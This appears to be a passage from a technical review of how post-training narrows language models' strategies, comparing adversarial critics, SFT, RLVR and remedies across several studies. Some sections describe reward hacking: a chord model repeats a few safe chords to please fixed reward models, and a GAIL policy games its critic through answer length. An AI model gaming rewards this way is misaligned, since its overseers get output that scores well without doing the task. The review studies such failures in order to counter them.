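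Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, trained a simulator of the people who use a mental health chatbot. They began with SFT on real conversations, which reduced the variety of the simulator's vocabulary. Three rounds of adversarial training then restored it step by step. Each round worked as follows:

1. The simulator produces conversations, and a new critic learns to distinguish them from real ones. After every user message, the critic estimates the probability that the conversation is real.
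2. Each message earns a reward equal to the change it causes in the log-odds of that estimate.
3. For the two messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives.
4. DPO trains the simulator to prefer the best alternative to the original, provided that the alternative made the conversation look more real and the original made it look less so.

The critic reads the conversation from the beginning, so it can detect when a simulated user keeps repeating a phrase. This gives it some of the advantage of a critic that judges several outputs together. Most of Zhu and colleagues' measures of variety, such as the proportion of different words, also apply to one conversation at a time, so they would not show that the simulator played the same talkative, anxious user in every conversation. An exception is MAUVE, which compares the whole distribution of simulated messages with the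 real one.

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) reported that inverse reinforcement learning balanced performance and diversity better than maximum likelihood. They tested T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarisation, school-level mathematics (GSM8K) and English-to-German translation. Their main measure of diversity was Self-BLEU, which is high when a model's outputs share many short word sequences with one another.

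Their main method, a version of an algorithm called IQLearn, has no critic. It minimises

loss = E_expert[−log π(a | s) + λ (v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′))²]

The first term is the maximum-likelihood loss for the expert's next token a, given the text so far, s. In the second term, s′ is the text after that token is added, and v is an estimate, computed from the model's output scores, of how well a text will turn out. The discount γ sets how much the future counts. The second term encourages the model to choose each token based partly on how the text will continue, and λ sets the term's weight. With λ at zero, the method is plain maximum likelihood.

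This method is very different from a GAN. All the training text comes from the expert, so the model can learn a strategy without first producing it in its own samples. The method also has no critic that could forget, be exploited or lag behind the policy. All it shares with GAIL is the theoretical starting point of reducing the mismatch between two distributions of behaviour.

IQLearn outperformed maximum likelihood on all three kinds of task, and with the T5 models it improved diversity more than performance. On translation, the setting that did best on the validation data raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Wulfmeier and colleagues also sampled the PaLM 2 models at several temperatures, to avoid mistaking extra randomness for a better model. IQLearn was ahead at low temperatures, but where accuracy was lower, maximum likelihood sometimes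 gave a better balance of accuracy and diversity.

The mathematics result is weak evidence about the diversity of strategies, because hardly any GSM8K problems can be solved in three different ways. The additional variety was probably in the wording.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried a version of IQLearn that adds samples from the model itself. On GSM8K it hardly changed accuracy but clearly increased diversity, so learning partly from its own text does not always make a model's output less diverse. But this version also relaxes the objective so that the model can stay closer to what it already writes, and this weaker imitation may explain the extra diversity.

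Wulfmeier and colleagues' closest test to a GAN was GAIL with a separate critic, which was much harder to train. The T5 models had to start from a maximum-likelihood checkpoint, and on one summarisation task they did considerably better when the maximum-likelihood loss stayed in place throughout. With PaLM 2, the researchers found GAIL very difficult to stabilise at all. One cause was that a language model's own output determines when its answer ends. The model can therefore avoid negative rewards from the critic by ending its answer at once, or collect more positive rewards by continuing to write. Length was the first thing to go wrong, as it was with the frozen critics, and without the maximum-likelihood loss the summaries often reached the maximum length.

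### Restoring variety in live music

In live accompaniment, a person plays a melody and a model chooses the chords without knowing which notes will come next. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to do this. They first used supervised training on existing songs. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded chords that fitted the melody according to a set of fixed reward models and penalized faults such as long silences. The model learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost any melody.

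Wu and colleagues then added the output of a critic to the reward. The critic learned to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. It trained at regular intervals for the first 200 steps. After that, it trained only when the model had been earning high scores from it, to keep it from improving much faster than the model. The critic had 67 rounds of training during 1,000 updates of the model.

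The table shows harmony (the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord) and diversity (the Vendi score of the chord sequences). The new songs come from a collection the model never trained on.

| | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, new songs | Diversity, new songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.37 | 29.5 | 0.36 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without the critic | 0.48 | 20.8 | 0.45 | 8.0 |
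| Reinforcement learning with the critic | 0.50 | 26.6 | 0.47 | 11.3 |
| Real chords | 0.73 | 27.9 | 0.78 | 11.0 |

The second and third rows differ only in the critic. Both runs had a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which did not prevent the loss of variety. The gain from the critic is larger than the variation between training runs. Over three random seeds, diversity on the test songs averaged 20.9 without the critic and 25.5 with it, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.5.

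The supervised model was the most varied, and on the new songs its chords were much more varied than the real ones. Its harmony was poor, so some of that variety probably came from chords that did not fit. The model with the critic was close to the real songs in variety on both sets, so it had hardly narrowed relative to the data it was imitating.

Most of these results came from experiments that used an algorithm called PPO. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Diversity was 16.9 without the critic and 26.6 with it, so the benefit does not depend on PPO.

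In the main experiment, the critic received only the chords. When it also received the melody, diversity fell from 26.6 to 23.5, perhaps because the critic could then memorise which chords went with which melody. Doubling the weight of the critic's reward left diversity about the same, at 26.3, but reduced harmony from 0.50 to 0.46.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. On average, they rated the model with the critic highest for harmony, speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. Its lead over an earlier reinforcement learning system was statistically significant for adaptation and control. One musician complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The earlier system was also trained on less data and without an entropy bonus, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of the critic. During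 these sessions, diversity was 12.5 for the supervised model, 9.8 for the earlier system and 11.8 for the model with the critic.

The diversity score relies on embeddings from one of the reward models that the policy trained against, so a policy could learn to produce chords whose embeddings differ in ways that listeners would not notice. This weakness is less of a concern because the musicians commented on the repetition they heard.

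### Why the results point both ways

Much of the disagreement disappears once each result is set beside its baseline.

| Experiment | Compared with | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD's toy test | Supervised training | Peaks covered | Narrower |
| *DIAL* | SFT | Vocabulary | Broader |
| IQLearn (no critic) | Maximum likelihood | Short word sequences | Broader |
| Music with a critic | Supervised training | Chord sequences | Narrower |
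| Music with a critic | Fixed reward alone | Chord sequences | Broader |

The two music rows describe the same model. A fixed reward gives high scores to the same few chords however often the model plays them. A critic that keeps learning can detect that those chords are typical of the model and lower their reward. The critic adds variety because the fixed reward had removed so much of it. Supervised training had not removed any, so there was none for the critic to restore.

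For reasoning, this suggests that training with both a critic and an answer key could preserve strategies that training with the answer key alone would lose, but that replacing SFT with a critic probably would not add any. The critic can help preserve strategies only if its input shows them. The music critic's input included every chord, whereas RARO's critic for mathematics receives only the final answer.

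The methods also differ in how far a model can move from the examples. IQLearn trains on expert text at every step. *DIAL* makes three rounds of corrections, aimed at the least realistic messages. GAD runs for about 1,600 adversarial steps with no further SFT, which gives any preference the critic has much more time to change the model.

Finally, a model can vary its outputs across prompts without varying its answers to any one prompt. Wu and colleagues computed their main diversity scores over the accompaniments to many melodies, so a model could score well while always playing the same chords for a given melody. Similarly, a reasoning policy might always pair the ends on the odd-numbers question, always use induction on a second question and always draw a diagram on a third. Its effective number of strategies would be three when pooled over the questions but only one on each question, and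 sampling it again would never produce a second approach to the same question.

GAD samples eight answers to every prompt during training. Researchers who saved those answers could run a better test without training another model, by measuring how similar the answers to each prompt are from the end of the warm-up to the last step.

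## How much other training methods narrow a model

A model trained against a critic may lose strategies for reasons unrelated to the critic. Most adversarial systems for language models train with GRPO or a similar algorithm, and some begin with SFT. Either can reduce diversity by itself, so to study adversarial imitation, researchers need to know how much diversity a model would lose without a critic.

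### Fine-tuning on one solution or several

Ju and colleagues argue that data sets with one solution per problem teach a model to settle on a single way of reasoning. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on sets of 300 solutions, either one for each of 300 problems or three for each of 100 problems. They also tried 225 problems with all 16 available solutions for each, using the same number of training updates. The table gives results on the hardest problems in MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems.

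| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.1% | 75.0% |
| One random solution per problem | 49.3% | 77.4% |
| Three random solutions per problem | 49.1% | 77.2% |
| Three solutions per problem, chosen to differ | 52.6% | 79.3% |
| All 16 solutions per problem | 47.2% | 77.8% |

Training on three random solutions per problem was no better than training on one, probably because most solutions to a given problem used the same strategy. Pass@16 improved when Ju and colleagues used their distance measure, RPD, to choose both the problems and the solutions. Choosing only the problems this way gave a pass@16 of 78.4%, and choosing only the solutions gave 77.4%, so much of the benefit came from picking problems that allow several approaches. Across three sets of problems, the chosen data raised pass@16 by an average of 2.8 points over one random solution per problem.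 The largest gain was 5 points on AIME 2024, or one and a half problems out of 30.

This experiment does not show that training on one solution narrows a model. The training raised pass@16 above the starting model's, and the comparison of diversity scores leaves out the starting model. Ju and colleagues rely on earlier studies for that claim, including *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

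Their diversity scores are also mixed. On problems that a model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, the average RPD between correct solutions was 15.8 after training on the chosen solutions and 15.2 after training on one solution per problem. On problems solved more often, the averages were 12.6 and 13.3 respectively. Ju and colleagues interpret this as the model exploring on hard problems and settling on one answer on easy ones. The differences are small, though, and they used RPD both to select the training data and to score the results.

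Moussa and colleagues provide better evidence that SFT can narrow a model. They built two collections of correct SQL queries written by their starting model, one from ordinary sampling and the other from a search for different strategies. They measured pass@128, the share of questions a model solves at least once in 128 attempts, on BIRD, a set of questions about real databases. The starting model scored 73.6%. SFT on the ordinary samples lowered the score to about 66%, while SFT on the varied collection resulted in 74.6%.

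### When the starting model overtakes the trained one

The best-known evidence on RLVR comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that trained models solved more problems than their starting models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had many. On AIME problems, they saw this reversal with 1,024 attempts per problem. They concluded that RLVR does not expand a model's reasoning capacity.

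Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with eight samples per problem and no KL penalty, then drew 256 answers to each test problem.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, starting model | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
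| MATH-500, after GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, starting model | 7.4% | 16.0% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, after GRPO | 10.8% | 19.1% | 26.3% | 36.2% | 46.7% |

The starting model overtakes the trained one between 4 and 8 samples on MATH-500 and at about 16 on AIME, where the gap at 256 samples is only two problems out of 30. The loss is clearer on OlympiadBench, a set of 675 problems. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered pass@256 there from 78.5% to 68.7%, a loss of about 66 problems.

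Chen and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. Training usually makes a model less random at any given temperature, so the trained models might solve some of the lost problems again at a higher temperature. A temperature sweep, like the one Caccia and colleagues ran on text GANs, would show how many.

Pass@256 for a problem stays above 99% as long as the model solves it in at least about 1.8% of attempts. A fall in pass@256 therefore comes from problems the model now solves very rarely or never, not from losing strategies on problems it still solves reliably.

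### The overtraining account

Chen and colleagues accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what Yue and colleagues inferred from it. Their argument starts from the value of a small improvement on one problem. If p is the chance that a single answer is correct, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is zero but about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Once a model solves a problem in one of its eight training samples, more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256. The updates still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, which Chen and colleagues call overtraining.

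Most of an ordinary training run is overtraining by this standard. The share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight samples rose from 16% to 64%. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with a particular number of correct samples. When they used only problems with no correct sample, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult test sets. Problems with more correct samples tended to produce larger declines. Under GRPO, a group of eight wrong answers produces no update, but Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 regardless of the rest of the group. Training on problems with no correct sample therefore consisted entirely of making the sampled mistakes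 less likely.

They also tracked the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems went from solvable to unsolved. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when a model learns to solve some new ones.

Chance accounts for some of this movement in both directions. If a model's ability had not changed, a single correct answer among two batches of 256 would be equally likely to fall in either batch. Five correct answers would all fall in the second batch only about 3% of the time. One correct answer after training and none before is weak evidence of a new ability, while five or more after training and none before is fairly strong evidence.

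The results suggest that a model can gain new abilities even when its pass@256 falls after training. The loss still matters, because the trained model solves fewer problems overall when it is given 256 attempts at each. The evidence is also limited to one model family, one training set and a single run of each method.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting each problem by how much further training could still raise pass@k. Problems with no correct sample get about three times the weight of those with one, and problems with four or more correct samples get no weight. This weighting kept pass@256 at or above the starting model's on all four test sets. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems. But pass@1 was slightly lower than with GRPO, for example 75.6% compared with 77.5% on MATH-500.

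Stopping training earlier also helped. On a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, pass@256 was 80.9% before training with a variant of REINFORCE that gives less weight to correct answers. It fell to 79.4% after 5 training passes and 77.9% after 20. However, pass@1 was about three points lower after 5 passes than after 20.

Longer training could likewise explain part of any narrowing in RARO, which needs more steps than RLVR.

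### Counting strategies after RLVR

Lee and colleagues found that the number of approaches in mathematics fell from 2.3 to 1.8 with GRPO. This is one baseline for adversarial imitation, so a similar fall there would not be evidence against the critic. Moussa and colleagues measured larger losses of diversity on SQL.

ELITEREPLAY is a training method that first builds an archive of varied correct database queries. The starting model writes queries, and a search procedure sorts the correct ones into cells by approach and structure. The procedure then prompts the model for solutions that use approaches not yet in the archive. During GRPO training, a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the archive, with a weight of 5%, keeps the model likely to produce those solutions. In the experiment, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters trained on 5,000 database questions for 100 steps.

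The table compares the results on BIRD. MaxRL is a reinforcement learning method that gives more weight to hard questions.

| Training | Pass@128 | U@128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| SFT on the varied archive, then GRPO | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary correct samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| ELITEREPLAY | 74.8% | 9.1 |

All the reinforcement learning methods that Moussa and colleagues compared raised the model's pass@1 from 25.3% to between 52% and 56%. But when given many samples, every method except ELITEREPLAY produced fewer distinct correct strategies than the starting model, even though more correct answers would normally mean more such strategies. ELITEREPLAY matched or exceeded the starting model's U@k up to 64 samples.

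ELITEREPLAY kept 62% of the starting model's correct strategies on BIRD, compared with 34–39% for GRPO, MaxRL and two other methods. The trained models sometimes ended up using mostly a strategy that the starting model had rarely used, so training did more than reinforce strategies that were already common.

The loss of strategies made models worse at handling ambiguous questions. A request for the "employees of a department", for example, could mean the current staff or everyone who has ever worked there. With 128 samples, the starting model produced correct queries for both readings on 37.0% of such questions. GRPO reduced this to 4.2%, while the figure with ELITEREPLAY was 27.0%.

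The second row of the table is relevant to adversarial training that begins with SFT, as GAD does. Fine-tuning on varied solutions added strategies, but 100 steps of GRPO removed them. Ju and colleagues had a more encouraging result, in which a model fine-tuned on varied solutions kept its lead after reinforcement learning, with a pass@16 of 82.1% compared with 79.1%. However, pass@16 measures how many problems a model solves rather than how many strategies it uses.

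### A judge's comparison for diffusion language models

Ahmadi and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in the words over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. Several sequences of steps can produce the same text, and a reward for the final answer does not distinguish between them. If one sequence happens to occur more often early in training, it receives more updates and becomes even more common, much like the drift the Diversity Decay Theorem describes.

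Their remedy, a trajectory-balance objective, defines a target distribution

p*(τ) = ref(τ) × exp(β r) ÷ Z

Here τ is the sequence of steps. The formula is the earlier one for the best policy under a KL penalty, except that a larger β now strengthens the effect of the reward. Training minimises the square of

log π(τ) − log ref(τ) − β r + log Z

which is zero for every sequence when the policy matches the target. A small added network learns to estimate log Z for each prompt.

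GPT-5.4 then judged which of two models had produced the more varied set of solutions to each problem, ignoring wording and layout. The table gives the share of problems on which it picked each model, counting only correct solutions. The rest were ties. ESPO is a standard reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Comparison | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
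|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance against the starting model | 12% to 5% | 31% to 19% |
| ESPO against the starting model | 8% to 10% | 31% to 34% |
| Trajectory balance against ESPO | 14% to 6% | 38% to 26% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the variety of correct solutions here, so losses as large as those on SQL are not inevitable. When wrong programs were included, the judge found the starting model more varied than ESPO on 44% of LiveCodeBench problems and less varied on 15%. Much of the variety ESPO removed was therefore probably among wrong programs.

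The judge saw all the correct solutions from each side's 16 attempts, so a more accurate model had more solutions in which to show variety. Trajectory balance was the most accurate method overall, which may have inflated its lead. The judge also chose between sets without counting strategies, so a win doesn't show how many more strategies the winning set contained.

It is also unclear why the method worked, since ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an optimum of the same form. *Beyond Mode Collapse* notes that FlowRL, a related method for ordinary language models, still minimises the reverse KL divergence. The benefit may come from keeping the model very close to the reference policy or from learning an estimate of the normalising constant Z, rather than from a target that favours variety.

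### Matching a distribution within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (May 2026) tries to approximate the forward KL divergence instead. For a group of sampled answers, it sets a target share for each one:

target share of answer i = exp(rᵢ/α) ÷ Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

With α = 1, if three answers are correct (reward 1) and one is wrong (reward 0), each correct answer gets a target share of 30% and the wrong one gets 11%. The method calculates the policy's own shares in the same way, using the average log-probability per token in place of r/α. It then adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

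Because log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, the added loss does little to protect rare strategies. If two correct 300-token solutions differ in probability by a factor of 100, entirely because the policy rarely chooses induction at the start, their log-probabilities differ by 4.6, or only 0.015 per token. The policy's shares would then be 50.4% and 49.6%, so close to equal that the added loss would hardly encourage induction. A strategy that no answer in the group uses has no target share.

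The published results measure the quality of solutions, not their variety. On text versions of problems such as finding a short route through many cities, the method scored 43.9% and GRPO scored 40.1%, where 100% matches a good conventional algorithm. Average accuracy on mathematics was 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. Better routes could come from wider exploration or from one improved method of searching. *Beyond Mode Collapse* interprets the trained model's lower entropy, relative to the GRPO model, as "structured diversity", but without a count of strategies, it could just as well mean less diversity.

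### Asking the model for another method

*ROAM-GRPO* (November 2026) targets strategies directly. When a model gets enough of its eight answers to a problem right, the problem leaves ordinary GRPO training and follows a different procedure:

1. The model receives one of its own correct solutions, labelled as the first method, and a request for a genuinely different one.
2. An answer key checks the new solutions, and a larger language model judges whether their reasoning is sound and how much they differ from the first method.
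3. The model trains by SFT on the most different valid solution, together with a short correct solution from its original attempts.

The experiment used a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters and 1,000 of the hardest MATH training problems. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the final models' test solutions by method. The new procedure produced 0.25 more methods per problem than GRPO among correct solutions to MATH problems. On Omni-MATH, which is harder, a version of the procedure that started with 5,000 steps of ordinary GRPO produced 0.10 more.

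After 6,000 steps, pass@1 accuracy on MATH was 55.5%, compared with 69.7% for GRPO. The higher number of solution methods is more impressive given that there were fewer correct solutions to find them in. But the published counts do not include the starting model, so they do not show whether training preserved existing strategies, recovered lost ones or taught new ones.

The variety sometimes helped the model solve more problems. On Omni-MATH, the delayed version's best checkpoint had a pass@16 of 46.0%, compared with 41.3% for GRPO's best checkpoint. The delayed version's results fluctuated in later steps, and the difference is less reliable because each method's best checkpoint was chosen using the test problems.

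### Training without a checker

For tasks without a checker, the main alternative to a learned critic is to use the model's own probabilities. An earlier method called RLPR lets a model write a reasoning trace, then rewards the trace according to how probable it makes a reference answer. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that this overfits the model to the exact wording of the reference. They add a small bonus when the model's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference:

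reward = 0.99 × R + 0.01 × (R − A), if R − A is between 0 and R/10

Here R and A are the average token probabilities of the reference answer and the model's answer. Outside that range, the bonus is zero. If R is 0.80 and A is 0.75, the bonus is 0.0005, on top of a main reward of 0.792. If A is 0.65, there is no bonus, because the model's answer may mean something different from the reference.

With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL scored an average of 1.3 points higher than RLPR on six reasoning tests and 9.5 points higher on seven tests of logic, programming and writing. These gains are surprisingly large for a bonus that is at most about a thousandth of the main reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which could magnify the bonus when the main rewards are nearly equal, but variation between training runs may also contribute to the gains.

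Huang and colleagues measured diversity by having another model reword the reference answers, then measuring the probability that the trained model assigned to the new versions. Models trained with DARL assigned them a higher probability than models trained with RLPR. DARL's policy entropy was also higher than RLPR's in the middle of training, but it later levelled off while RLPR's kept rising.

Neither measurement separates strategy from wording. RLPR and DARL reward any trace that makes the reference answer probable, so, like a critic that sees only answers, they don't directly encourage a model to keep several strategies. Counting the strategies a model uses after RLPR or DARL training would be the most useful baseline for adversarial imitation on tasks without a checker.

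### Which remedies would work with a learned critic

Several of these methods require a way to check whether an answer is correct, which adversarial imitation usually lacks. The table's last column is an inference from how each method works, because the published experiments did not use a learned critic.

| Method | Information it needs | Usable with a critic alone? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on varied solutions | Several solutions per problem | Yes, before adversarial training |
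| Weighting by the number of correct samples | A correctness check | No |
| ELITEREPLAY | An archive of varied correct solutions | Yes, if experts supply the archive |
| Trajectory balance | Any numerical reward | Yes |
| Distribution matching | Any numerical reward | Yes |
| *ROAM-GRPO* | A correctness check and a judge | No |
| DARL | A reference answer | Yes, as an added reward |

A critic's score is a poor substitute for the missing correctness check. *ROAM-GRPO*, for example, trains the model directly on each alternative solution that passes. If a critic gave a faulty proof a high score because it resembled an expert's, the model would learn that proof as a valid method.

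Trajectory balance and distribution matching, the two methods that accept any numerical reward, would respond differently to a critic with a slight preference. If a critic gave induction 0.01 more reward than pairing, trajectory balance with a strong reward weight would favour induction by the same huge factor as GRPO with a weak KL penalty. In distribution matching with α = 1, the target share of a solution by induction would be only 1% larger than that of a solution by pairing. However, distribution matching is added to a GRPO loss, which could still magnify the preference.

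Replay looks the most promising of these methods because the data for adversarial imitation already contain expert solutions. A developer could keep a small SFT loss on several expert solutions per question throughout adversarial training. This would raise the probability of a strategy even after the policy had stopped using it, which a critic cannot do. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that GAIL worked better on one task when they kept the maximum-likelihood loss, which suggests that the two losses can work together. A fair test would also need a run with the same replay but no critic, because otherwise researchers could credit the critic with variety that replay had preserved.

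## What narrowing would mean for exploration and repeated sampling

Losing a strategy does little harm on questions that a policy can still answer another way. It does more harm on harder questions, where the lost strategy may be the only one that works. Further training may then make no progress because none of the policy's attempts succeeds, and a user who samples many answers may get the same failure every time.

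### Why a policy can't relearn what it never samples

GRPO learns only from answers that the policy samples. Suppose that only induction works on some hard question, and that training visits the question ten times with 16 samples each. A policy that uses induction 10% of the time will almost certainly use it in at least one of those 160 samples. If the policy uses induction 0.1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that none of the samples will use it. In that case, with an answer key as the reward, every answer fails and the policy learns nothing from the question. A critic that gives induction higher scores doesn't help either, because none of the answers it scores use induction.

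Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument formally. They call a solution reachable if its probability exceeds a small threshold, and show that training stalls when no correct solution is reachable. Having very few correct solutions within reach also causes trouble. If K reachable solutions are correct and M are wrong, a policy that is right with probability C has an entropy of at most

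H_b(C) + C log K + (1 − C) log M

where H_b(C) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome alone. As C approaches 1, this limit approaches log K. A policy with one reachable correct solution must therefore become deterministic as it improves, while a policy with eight can keep an entropy of up to 2.1. However, the theorem counts texts, so eight rewordings of one proof would raise the limit as much as eight different proofs.

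Narrowing on easy questions can also spread to hard ones. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that as models concentrated on correct answers to the questions they could solve, they also gave fewer different answers to the questions they couldn't solve. It distinguishes exploring widely during training from producing varied answers at the end, since neither guarantees the other. With mode cycling, for example, a model explores widely during training but doesn't produce varied answers at the end.

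### Whether diversity before training predicts the gain

If variety helps a policy learn, models that start reinforcement learning with more of it should end up better. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by GRPO. Accuracy after SFT often predicted final accuracy poorly, explaining only 43% of the variation for one Llama model. Pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out reasoning examples predicted it much better. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. But pass@k depends on a model's general ability as well as its variety, so these correlations can't show that variety caused the gains.

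In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) ran a more controlled test. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems for different lengths of time, then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps. The table shows averages over three seeds. The last two columns come from a separate evaluation with more samples per problem.

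| Passes of SFT | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 before GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

The version with the most SFT had the highest pass@1 before GRPO and the lowest peak during it. Pass@64 before GRPO ranged only from 90% to 93%, so it would not have predicted the difference. Aphale and Liu's explanation starts from the expected variance of right-or-wrong rewards in a group of g answers, each correct with probability p:

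expected variance = p(1 − p)(g − 1) ÷ g

In one run, the version with the most SFT fell to a pass@1 of 2%. At that level, 85% of groups of eight samples contain only failures and produce no update. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model started at a pass@1 of 35% or more, and its results after GRPO hardly depended on the length of SFT.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the falling peaks suggest. In the larger evaluation, the shortest and longest SFT runs differed by only 4.4 points after GRPO. The longest run's final pass@10 in that evaluation was also higher than its peak in the smaller one, so the two evaluations are not directly comparable. The entropy figures cover only the start of an answer, where they may reflect wording more than strategy. Longer SFT could also have harmed later training in ways unrelated to diversity.

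Some models recover from low entropy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) restarted GRPO from an early and a late checkpoint of each of three earlier training runs. Entropy had collapsed by the late checkpoint in all three. Within 40 steps, two of the late checkpoints nearly matched the accuracy of their early counterparts (14.2% against 14.6%, and 14.8% against 15.1%). The third, whose entropy had collapsed the most, did not recover.

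Two other studies suggest that early diversity helps, but other factors could explain their results. In *PRISM* (2026), a form of SFT designed to preserve variety led to a higher pass@64 than ordinary SFT both before and after reinforcement learning, but the full method also added noise during reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a late SFT checkpoint collapsed during reinforcement learning despite having a higher pass@1 than an earlier one. Its mismatch between training and generation probabilities was also about five times as large, which could have caused the collapse by itself.

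### Adding an expert's choices to the model's own attempts

Jiang and colleagues' method, MENTOR, brings in solutions that the policy would rarely find alone. In each group, the policy writes some answers by itself and others with help from a stronger model. For the assisted answers, each token comes from the mixture

π_mix = (1 − w) × π_policy + w × π_expert, with w = min(1, H/γ)

Here H is the policy's entropy at that token, and γ is a cutoff based on the entropies in the batch. The expert therefore has the most influence where the policy is uncertain. All answers are scored against an answer key. An assisted answer affects training only if it scores higher than the policy's average unassisted answer, and the weight of assisted answers shrinks over time.

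With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, MENTOR averaged 46.7% over nine tests. Ordinary GRPO and LUFFY, which adds complete expert solutions to each group, both averaged 42.8%. Jiang and colleagues also report that MENTOR raised pass@32 by an average of 9.2%, while LUFFY raised it by less and GRPO left it flat or lowered it. The model trained with LUFFY often copied the expert's "okay" and "wait", while the one trained with MENTOR mainly picked up words such as "verify" and "check". This suggests that selective guidance reduces the copying of style, but Jiang and colleagues did not count solution methods.

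MENTOR would do less for a policy that has already collapsed. Suppose the first token determines the strategy, and the policy chooses pairing 99.9% of the time and induction 0.1%. Its entropy at that token is 0.008. With a cutoff of 1, the expert gets a weight of 0.8%, so even if the expert uses induction 20% of the time, the mixture uses it 0.26% of the time. Complete expert solutions do not have this limitation. MENTOR also needs the expert's token probabilities, whereas adversarial imitation usually has only the expert's texts.

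### Equal accuracy with different variety

Pass@1 can hide a large difference in what repeated sampling achieves. Consider three made-up models, each with a pass@1 of 50%:

- **The varied model** uses two strategies equally often. On every problem, one of them works and the other always leads to the same wrong answer.
- **The narrow model** always uses the same strategy, which works on half the problems and leads to the same wrong answer every time on each of the others.
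- **The careless model** always uses one strategy that could solve every problem, but it slips half the time, and each slip gives a different wrong answer.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Majority vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 50% | Nearly 100% | 50% |
| Narrow | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Careless | 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The narrow model fails on the same problems every time, so extra samples don't help. It also can't learn from an answer key, because the answers in each group sampled for a problem are either all right or all wrong. The other two models nearly always produce groups with both right and wrong answers.

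Pass@16 requires only one correct answer among the 16 samples. A majority vote requires the correct answer to be the most common one, so it works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. Voting doesn't require varied strategies, and it helps the careless model most. Selection by a critic requires at least one correct answer and a critic that can recognise it. Its accuracy can't exceed pass@16 on the same samples, and a poor critic can do worse than a random choice.

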